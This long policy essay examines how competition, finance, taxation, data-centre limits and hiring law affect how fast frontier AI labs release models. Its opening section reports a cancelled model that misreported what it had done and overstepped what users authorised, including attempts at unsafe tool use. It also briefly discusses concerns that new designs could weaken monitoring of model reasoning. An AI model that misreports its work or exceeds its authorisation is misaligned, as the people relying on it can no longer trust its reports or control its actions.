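OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company acted on test results before any customer had used the model. It had planned to release the model within days or weeks, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

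GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but worse at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done and at staying within what they had authorised. For example, it sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. A model must get past some obstacles to be useful, but one that always finds a way round them may ignore its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra's ability to work unsupervised, which would have helped sell it, may therefore have been connected to the fault that kept it off the market.

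A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its files needs to know what the agent did there, and OpenAI would have risked losing such customers. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

OpenAI also had a substitute ready. On 29 September it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's standard price for programmers. OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, but the next Astra model arrived on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for an upgrade. Even a 47-day delay is slightly shorter than the roughly seven weeks that a typical leader stays on top of Epoch AI's index.

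*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's release schedule that month as "breakneck". Releasing models this quickly leaves less time to test each one, but it also makes a launch easier to cancel. OpenAI had another model ready in seven weeks, whereas a company that releases one major model a year would lose a year's product by withdrawing it.

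### What did restraint cost?

Any penalty for OpenAI's pauses and cancelled model would be most visible in its fundraising. Its autumn round raised $15 billion, about half of what it first wanted, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The investors knew about the pauses and the cancellation. They included T. Rowe Price and Coatue Management, according to Nairametrics, which attributes the shortfall to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure.

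A comparison with Anthropic supports that explanation. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that some investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic by 25 percent, from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 17 percent below the $1.5 trillion that two investors said it had first wanted. If investors had been punishing OpenAI for cancelling its flagship, its valuation should have fallen further than Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had also paused some training and called for slower development, and its figures came only from talk before a share sale.

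Even if restraint alone had reduced OpenAI's valuation, the direct cost to its owners would have been small. To raise $15 billion, they gave up

$15 billion ÷ $1.25 trillion = 1.2 percent

of the company. At the $1.4 trillion in Bloomberg's reports, they would have given up about 1.07 percent. The difference is worth roughly $1.6 billion. Raising $15 billion less than planned matters more, but OpenAI still had money from its record round in March.

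OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Anthropic's grew by 45 percent in the same quarter. ChatGPT reached about 100 million paying users. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because its costs rose more than its revenue.

These results are only a partial test. The quarter included the August pause and most of the September one, but customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. The quarter also ended two days after OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so any sales lost to Google or Anthropic because of that decision would appear in the fourth-quarter results.

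Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow development had alarmed some start-ups that use their models. A start-up may plan a product around abilities it expects the next model to have, so a long delay could leave it with nothing to sell. Sarah Friar said slower releases wouldn't hurt OpenAI because existing models already offer a "massive" amount of intelligence, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Her argument applies more to a business that has barely begun to use AI than to a start-up waiting for the next model.

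Restraint didn't obviously make recruitment harder either. Cat Wu left Anthropic for OpenAI within weeks of the cancelled launch, but one hire is little evidence, and OpenAI was losing safety researchers at the same time.

So far, pauses of a few weeks seem to have done these companies little harm. Nobody has tried a six-month pause, which could do far more than ten times as much harm if customers left for good.

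### Employees who want to slow down

In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, but employees have also used it to argue for more caution. OpenAI promised that year to give 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

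Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had left a month earlier because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned as part of their pay. Kokotajlo refused, with about $1.7 million at stake. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox revealed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares this way.

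Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that month that he left before his shares vested. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but he thought Anthropic was doing its best and stayed at the company.

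Pachocki's position changed too. He resigned in support of Altman in 2023, and later returned and became OpenAI's chief scientist. In September 2026 he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Other employees backed a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees risk less by signing a letter than by resigning, but those who stay can still influence decisions about training and release.

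Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers also argued the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

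The dispute was over what outsiders may know about new model designs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. The three researchers had warned that some possible new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI suspected them of passing design secrets to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The public evidence doesn't show which side is right.

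Competition makes this conflict hard to avoid, because the details that would help an outside evaluator judge a new design could also help a rival copy it. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees' access, but it told employees not to share model designs with METR's staff. OpenAI let METR and Redwood researchers work inside the company during a trial, and METR said OpenAI removed some findings from what METR could share.

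Safety researchers have so far had much less leverage than the staff who brought Altman back. Those employees threatened to leave together and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. People who resigned over safety have mostly left alone or in small groups, and their employers could replace them or carry on without them. If the people who train the models jointly threatened to quit over a particular release, management would find the threat much harder to ignore.

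## Which rules on finance and computing could reach the pressure?

Governments, lenders and investors can slow releases by giving a company less reason to hurry, either by making winning less valuable or by reducing what it loses by waiting. They can also limit its money and computing capacity, which slows development however much the company wants to hurry. The second approach can undermine the first, because a company that is short of money has more reason to rush out a product.

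| Lever | What it would change | Who can use it | Status in December 2026 | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure to investors | The cost of hiding a problem | Securities regulators, shareholders, courts | General duties in force | Vague statements |
| Directors' freedom to delay | Fear of lawsuits | Legislatures, courts | Already broad in Delaware | None needed; directors can still choose speed |
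| Funding without launch or capability targets | The reward for meeting a target early | Investors | Legal if both sides agree | Informal pressure |
| Pause clauses in loans and supply contracts | The cost of waiting | Lenders, suppliers, developers | Legal if both sides agree | False pauses, secret training |
| Competition review of supplier investments | Access to suppliers' money | Competition authorities | Several US inquiries open | Non-voting shares, licences |
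| Supervision of lenders | Access to debt | Bank regulators | General powers in force | Bonds, lenders other than banks |
| Windfall taxes and commitments | The size of the prize | Legislatures; developers by promise | No US federal tax of this kind | Moving or reinvesting profits |
| Data-centre limits | Computing capacity | States, local councils, grid operators | In force in some places, proposed in others | Building elsewhere |

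### What companies must tell investors

Anthropic has warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni (2026) describe in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had reported elsewhere that about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

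Investors could track a number like that each quarter and compare it across companies, which they can't do with a list of warnings. Regulators could also ask companies to report how long they tested before each launch and any departure from their published safety policies.

Evidence from mining suggests that this kind of disclosure can work. A 2010 law made listed US mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners weren't covered. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent. However, government inspectors were already recording mine violations in a standard way, whereas AI developers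 mostly choose their own tests and so could make the figures look better without making a model safer.

Companies can also be liable for misleading investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator said that after a fatal crash, Boeing had assured the public that the 737 MAX was safe, although the company knew of a problem with the flight-control software. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

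OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded, but the rules against securities fraud also cover private sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, can act against false claims to customers. It is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers and is expected to seek testimony from their executives, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

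These rules punish false statements, not fast releases, so a company can avoid most of the risk by promising less. The penalties also tend to come late, as with Boeing, which paid only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

Disclosure can reward faster releases. Anthropic's draft prospectus told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. In October, OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. It told them that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If regulators made every developer report its launches and benchmark scores each quarter, investors could more easily penalise those that had fallen behind. Publishing figures on safety work after a launch would carry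 less of this risk.

### Letting directors wait

Directors rarely need new legal permission to delay a product. Delaware courts seldom overrule a decision that informed directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even at an ordinary company such as Alphabet. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors still more discretion.

Giving directors extra freedom might not slow a company down. More than 30 US states have laws that let directors consider employees and communities as well as shareholders. Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk (2016), in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, found that firms produced more patents, and more widely cited ones, after their state passed such a law. Directors who feel less short-term pressure may fund more research.

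A legal duty on directors would go further. Delaware law already requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their company's business. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders argued that Boeing's board had no proper system for learning of safety problems. A Delaware court let the case go ahead in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. But an AI developer's board could meet this duty by setting up a safety committee and reading its reports, even if it then approved every launch.

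Legislators could require a developer's board to hear from an outside evaluator before each high-risk release, vote on the release and record its reasons. Directors would then find it harder to say later that nobody had warned them, though the rule wouldn't force a delay.

### Funding without a deadline

Without any new law, investors can keep their funding from creating a deadline by paying on fixed dates instead of when a company launches a model or reaches a capability milestone.

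Nvidia's original 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI tied payments to construction, starting with $10 billion for the first gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the cost of each gigawatt at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for Nvidia hardware. OpenAI would have had to find about $40 billion elsewhere for every gigawatt, which would have increased its need for revenue, although the payment conditions didn't directly reward an early release.

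A date-based contract avoids both problems, but an investor can still tell management that the next funding round depends on the next model. This approach therefore works best for companies that already have enough money for several years.

### A clause that allows a pause

Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its computing capacity during a pause. The company has warned that slower growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

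Some lenders already accept clauses that let a borrower postpone payments after a natural disaster. Grenada used one after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 to postpone payments on its bonds without defaulting. An outside insurance fund's estimate of the damage triggered the relief, so bondholders didn't have to rely on the government's own claim.

A safety pause needs a similar outside check. It also needs a definition. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article from June 2026, distinguishes a governed pause, which stops work on the next model before its release, from the forced withdrawal of a model already in use. By its account, the US government had ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models that month. The draft below covers only governed pauses:

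1. The company may declare a safety pause when it stops training a model, or holds one back, because of a danger described in its published safety policy. An evaluator that both sides chose when they signed this contract must confirm within 14 days that the danger justifies stopping.
2. During the pause, missing a revenue, growth or launch target does not count as a default and does not raise the interest rate.
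3. The company pays in full for the computing capacity it uses. It may postpone half of its payments for idle capacity for up to a year, with interest. The supplier may rent that capacity to others in the meantime.
4. A pause lasts up to 90 days. The evaluator may extend it once, by up to 90 days.
5. The company may keep serving customers and doing safety research. It may not train or release a more capable model anywhere, and the evaluator may inspect its computing records at every supplier.
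6. If the company breaks rule 5, it pays three percentage points of extra interest on the postponed sums and can't use this clause again for three years.

Suppose a failing company tries to abuse this clause. It owes $10 billion a quarter for computing and has lost so many customers that 40 percent of its capacity is idle. It finds a minor fault in its next model and declares a pause. Almost every frontier model has some fault, so the evaluator may give the company the benefit of the doubt. The company can then postpone

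½ × 40% × $10 billion = $2 billion a quarter,

or about $4 billion over a full 180-day pause. At 9 percent interest, postponing that sum for a year costs $360 million.

In return, the company must hold back its next model for up to six months. This is a bad bargain if it was counting on that model to win back customers. If it had already given up on the model, it gets a cheap emergency loan that it may never repay, so lenders would charge for that risk in advance. This abuse costs lenders money but doesn't make AI development more dangerous, because the company really has stopped.

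A pause in name only is worse for safety. The company could postpone its payments while training on chips from a supplier it has hidden from the evaluator, or it could describe capability research as safety research. A penalty of three points of extra interest on $4 billion is $120 million a year, which a developer might pay for a six-month head start. Making the whole debt due at once would deter more cheating, but a company that was caught might then be desperate enough to sell whatever model it had.

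The clause would help most when managers already want to stop but fear their creditors. It would do little to ease the fear of losing to a rival. Lenders have no duty to offer it, but a government could require the clause whenever it guarantees a developer's debts.

### Reviewing suppliers' investments

Competition authorities have begun to examine chip and cloud companies' investments in developers. The FTC's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud services. To varying degrees, they also gave the cloud companies exclusive rights, a say in their decisions, and confidential information about their finances and models.

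Grogan argues that an ordinary venture investor would press a developer to spend less on computing, while an investor that also sells the developer its computing has no reason to. If competition authorities limited investments by computing suppliers, developers might build fewer data centres.

So far, rules on finance and computing haven't affected the pressure to release frontier models. FTC staff studied three partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers but made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law, and the information they collected from the companies ran only to September 2024. Anthropic has since signed contracts with at least eight suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them. Britain's competition authority looked at the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation.

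The US Justice Department has asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company has pressured customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries can take years and may lead to no action. The department is also investigating whether Nvidia used a licensing deal with the chip maker Groq to avoid a merger review. Even if the department finds fault, it would probably fine Nvidia and leave the deal in place, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

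Suppliers can also buy non-voting shares. Under US law, companies must generally notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares, but not before purchases of non-voting ones. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares that it says belong mainly to strategic business partners. The authorities can still challenge such an investment, but the companies don't have to wait for approval.

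Competition authorities aren't trying to slow AI development. In August 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His main worry was that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction might squeeze AI developers. If the FTC prevents that, more developers may be able to afford to compete, and in Gan's model more competitors give each developer a stronger incentive to hurry. Competition review would slow releases only if it blocked funding that no other investor replaced.

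### Supervising the lenders

Bank regulators could limit how much banks lend against data centres, or make them hold more capital in case the loans fail. US national banks generally can't lend more than 15 percent of their capital to a single borrower. These rules exist to protect banks, but stricter ones would also leave developers with less money for chips.

If rules limit bank lending, other lenders may replace it. In 2013, three US regulators warned banks against risky loans to heavily indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* that the largest banks reduced this lending while lenders outside the banking system increased it, partly with money borrowed from banks. Two of the regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025.

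AI developers have similar alternatives. Blackstone, which isn't a bank, is helping finance Anthropic's chip leases. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and would like to borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). With that rating, it could sell bonds to pension funds and insurers.

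Tighter credit would also affect some developers much more than others. Google can pay for many of its data centres out of profits, while OpenAI expects to need outside money for years. If lenders withdrew, OpenAI would have less computing power for research but more reason to rush out products to bring in cash. Nobody has estimated which effect would be stronger.

A government could give a cautious developer the money it lacks, so that it doesn't have to hurry. But if public money saves a company that would otherwise have dropped out, or pays for a new national developer, it adds a competitor and gives every company more reason to hurry. Public funding is less likely to backfire if it replaces existing debt and comes with a pause clause.

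### Taxing the winner

In Gan's model, halving π, the prize's share of the companies' total final value, slows the race sharply. A tax can reduce π only if it takes a larger percentage from the winner than from the losers.

Suppose the winner of a three-company race ends up worth $2 trillion and each loser $500 billion. The prize is the extra $1.5 trillion, so in trillions of dollars

π = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.5,

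which is Gan's baseline. A 50 percent tax on all three companies would halve the prize and the losers' businesses alike, leaving π at 0.5. A tax of two-thirds on value above $500 billion would take $1 trillion from the winner and nothing from the losers:

π = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.25.

A two-thirds tax rate would be more than three times the 21 percent federal rate on US companies' profits. Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but a tax this steep would face strong opposition.

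Some evidence from the oil industry suggests that such taxes change behaviour. The United States had a windfall tax on domestic oil from 1980 to 1988. In *Taxes and US Oil Production* (2018), Nirupama Rao found that when the after-tax price fell by 10 percent, Californian wells produced about 3 percent less. But an oil company can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, whereas a developer that waits may lose the prize to a rival.

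A badly designed tax could speed up development. Companies usually deduct costs before they calculate taxable profit, so a developer close to the threshold could spend the money on research and chips instead of paying tax on it. It could also move profits to another country. Taxing share values would remove the incentive to overspend, but it would be hard to apply to unlisted companies such as OpenAI. Under any tax, developers would still gain prestige from being first.

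Companies could also volunteer to give up some of their financial gains from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers commit to donating part of any extremely large future profits. OpenAI set a related limit in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, which made it easier to raise money. A voluntary commitment is hard to rely on if a company can renegotiate it once it needs more capital.

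### Limits on data centres

Texas paused approvals for data centres in August 2026. In 2025 the state had passed a law requiring large new electricity users to be able to cut consumption in an emergency. That law is meant to keep the grid reliable, and the pause appears to have a similar aim. Lawmakers in New York, Georgia and other states have proposed moratoria, mostly over electricity bills, water and effects on local communities.

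Some proposals concern the pace of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Such limits may become more popular. The Korea Times links AI to a Democratic victory in the November midterm elections that brought in politicians sceptical of data centres.

Earlier limits on data centres did little to stop their growth. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Ireland's grid operator almost stopped accepting new data-centre connections around Dublin in 2021. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use still rose from 14 percent that year to 22 percent in 2024, largely because sites with existing contracts kept expanding.

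A freeze on new sites can also protect whoever already has the most capacity. Suppose one developer has four gigawatts running, while its rival has two and is waiting for approval to build three more. A freeze would hold the rival at two gigawatts, when it would otherwise have reached five and taken the lead. A developer that expects a freeze also has a reason to get as many projects approved as it can beforehand.

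Even an equal cut for everyone might slow research less than expected. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace. A company with 25 percent fewer chips for research would therefore still work at

√0.75 ≈ 87 percent

of its former speed. It could avoid even that loss by taking chips away from customers. In Gan's baseline, half of all computing goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. If total capacity falls by a quarter, the company can keep its capability research at full size by giving it two-thirds of what is left. If safety keeps its 5 percent share, the computing available to customers falls by more than half.

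A developer that depends on sales couldn't do this for long, but Google and Meta could cover the lost revenue from their other businesses. Any of these developers could also protect research by cutting safety work, unless the authority that approves its electricity supply required a minimum amount of safety work as a condition of connection.

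## Which rules on hiring could reach the pressure?

A few researchers can take a developer's methods with them when they leave, and companies have long used contracts to prevent this. A *non-compete clause* bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. *Garden leave* is a paid period after resignation in which the employee may not work for anyone else. A *no-poach agreement* is a promise between employers not to recruit each other's staff. The staff may never learn of the agreement.

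| Place | Non-compete clause | Garden leave | No-poach agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Void, wherever the employee signed it | Hard to impose, because staff can usually quit at once | Illegal unless a genuine joint project needs it |
| Other US states | Depends on the state | Depends on the state and the contract | Same federal law as in California |
| Britain | Enforceable if reasonable | Lawful | Usually illegal |

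California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. A company can sue a former employee who takes trade secrets, but it can't stop that person from immediately starting work at a rival.

In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide, including about thirty million existing contracts (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). A Texas judge struck it down before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and it now challenges individual employers instead. The rule would have changed little for researchers in California, who were already free to move.

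Google DeepMind, based in London, can restrict its staff much more. According to former employees cited by TechSpot, people working on Gemini often face six-month non-competes, and senior researchers face year-long ones. Some receive full pay while they wait. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that Google described its terms as standard. Press accounts use "non-compete" and "garden leave" almost interchangeably, but someone on garden leave is usually still an employee, so a ban on non-competes alone wouldn't free them.

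### Britain's planned reform

On 9 October 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, pledged a law to stop non-compete clauses from blocking hiring by promising start-ups. Companies including ElevenLabs and Synthesia had campaigned for the change, according to Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startups and scaleups* (2026). The head of a start-up trade body told the site that easier hiring would let British companies grow faster.

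The October Budget extended the promise to the whole economy. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) points out that it didn't choose between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold. The government plans to give details in early 2027 and legislate later, so DeepMind's clauses remained lawful in December 2026. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) lists earlier attempts in 2016, 2020 and 2023, none of which became law.

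Britain's competition authority favours banning non-compete clauses for lower earners and limiting their length for everyone else, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). DeepMind's researchers would almost certainly be subject to the limit rather than the ban. The three-month limit that ministers proposed in 2023 would shorten a senior researcher's wait to join a competitor from a year to three months.

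Employers could partly replace non-competes with longer notice periods, which staff would spend on garden leave. Ward-Brennan expects this in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026), and Mondaq notes that some employers already did it after the 2023 proposal. A limit on notice periods would prevent this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests that the government may consider such a limit, or may require employers to pay people while they are bound by a non-compete.

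Requiring employers to pay researchers they keep idle would hardly deter a frontier developer from the practice. Paying 100 researchers $1 million each to sit idle for a year would cost $100 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic was spending annually on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026. A start-up could not afford the same protection.

### Agreements between employers

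In the 2000s several technology companies secretly agreed not to approach each other's staff. Apple had such agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had others with Intel and Intuit. In 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

The US Justice Department sued all six companies in September 2010. They settled the same day by promising not to make such agreements for five years, and paid no fine. Employees then brought a class action for lost pay on behalf of about 64,000 people. In 2014 a judge rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low. The four companies eventually paid $415 million, or about $6,500 per employee before legal fees. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled separately for $20 million.

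In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), Matthew Gibson compared salaries reported on the website Glassdoor at these companies and similar ones, before and after the Justice Department's investigation. He estimated that the agreements had reduced pay by 5.6 percent.

It would probably be illegal for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to promise not to recruit each other's researchers, even if they did it so that none of them needed to hurry a launch to keep its staff. US courts generally treat an agreement not to compete for workers as unlawful in itself, without asking whether it did more good than harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to dangerous work. The Court held that competitors can't justify ending competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

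The FTC and the Justice Department warned in their January 2025 guidelines on business practices affecting workers that a no-poach agreement may be a crime, even if it is informal and unwritten. They added that exchanging information about pay can also break the law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the guidelines because the agencies issued them days before a change of administration. The guidelines explain how the agencies read the law but don't bind courts.

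Prosecutors have had trouble winning criminal no-poach cases. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, and the next year a judge ended a case against aerospace managers. Civil lawsuits would be the larger threat to AI developers. If a no-poach pact covered 5,000 researchers earning $1 million each and cut their pay by Gibson's 5.6 percent, the researchers would lose $280 million a year. Successful plaintiffs can claim three times their loss, which here would be $840 million for each year.

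Companies can agree to a narrower restriction if a real joint project needs it. For example, two developers that lend staff to a shared safety laboratory could promise not to recruit those people while the project lasts. Congress could also create an exemption from antitrust law, as it did in 2004 for the system that matches new doctors with hospitals. An exemption for AI would be hard to justify unless the companies also accepted a limit on development, because otherwise it would lower their staff costs and might not benefit the public.

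A pact also fails if an important rival stays out. Facebook refused to limit its recruitment of Google's staff, and in 2010 Google gave its employees a 10 percent raise partly to keep them. An American pact today would leave Chinese developers and new start-ups free to recruit.

### What happened when states changed their laws

Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) uses patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. After the repeal, the rate in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to those states. It fell more among inventors with narrow specialities or skills closely tied to one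 company.

Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (2022), by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, found that these workers then changed jobs 11 percent more often and that pay for new hires rose by 4 percent. It also found, across 30 states, that technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes earned about 5 percent less over the next eight years than those who started in a state with no enforcement.

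Both studies use changes that individual companies didn't choose, so they are better evidence than a simple comparison of California with other states. But neither covers anyone like today's frontier researchers. Patent records miss people who move without patenting again, and Hawaii's technology sector is small.

Cutting departures by 8 percent wouldn't keep a method secret for long. Suppose 20 people at a developer understand a new training method, and each has a 21 percent chance of leaving for a rival within a year, roughly the departure rate of OpenAI's research and engineering staff. If an enforceable non-compete cuts that chance by 8 percent, to 19.3 percent, the chance that all 20 stay rises only from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Several will probably leave either way, so making leavers wait before they join a rival matters more than discouraging people from leaving.

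Much of what a researcher knows can lose its value during a wait before starting a new job. Models have held the top place on Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about four times during a six-month wait and about seven times during a year. Details of a particular training run would be out of date by then, though a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running would stay useful for longer.

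### Would less movement slow the race?

A manager who knows that researchers can't quickly take a method to a rival can take longer to test a finished model. Longer leads might also let a developer such as Anthropic keep a promise that applies only when it is well ahead.

But a more durable lead also raises κ, the value of a head start in Gan's model. If restrictions on movement raised it by a quarter, the racing hurdle would become

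0.75% + 1.25 × 7.5% ≈ 10.1% a month,

compared with 8.25 percent in the baseline. Companies would then be less willing to delay. Which effect is stronger depends partly on a company's position, because a leader could relax while the others had more to gain from overtaking it.

Research on innovation gives some reason to expect that enforcing noncompetes would slow progress overall. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, 2023) compared US states as their laws changed and found that an average-sized move towards enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the following ten years. Jessica Jeffers (2024) found that enforcement led to fewer new companies but more investment by established ones that rely on skilled staff. For AI, that could mean fewer independent ideas and more spending on chips by the leading companies.

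Restrictions also protect those companies from internal critics. A researcher who thinks a release is reckless has less leverage if leaving means months out of the field, perhaps without pay. Under such restrictions, the people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic would have had to wait before starting a rival that put more weight on safety. But Anthropic also added a competitor, which in Gan's model makes every company less willing to wait.

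The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI complicates the argument about dissent. If non-competes had been enforceable, Microsoft's offer of jobs to the staff would have been worth much less, and the board that dismissed Altman would have had a better chance of prevailing. Being free to leave gives staff power, which they may use to push for caution or to oppose it.

Enforcing non-competes in California would therefore be a poor way to slow AI. It would certainly lower pay and strengthen current leaders, but it could either ease or intensify the race. Other employment rules have more predictable but mostly small effects.

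| Lever | Speed of development | Spread of know-how | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competes and garden leave | Unclear | Slower | Employers gain, staff lose |
| No-poach pact | Unclear | Somewhat slower; staff can still apply elsewhere | Employers gain, staff lose |
| Merger review of acquihires | Little change; may preserve competitors | Slightly slower | Founders and investors may lose a sale |
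| Tighter work visas | Slower in the country that tightens them | Shifts abroad | Richest employers gain an advantage |
| Share awards protected during a pause | Makes a pause easier | Little change | Staff gain, shareholders pay |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Slower if someone can act on the report | Little change | Little change |
| Public-sector posts | Slightly slower | Governments learn more | Staff usually earn less |

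### Reviewing deals for whole teams

In a 2024 acquihire, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI. It paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum. In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept AI and about two-thirds of its employees.

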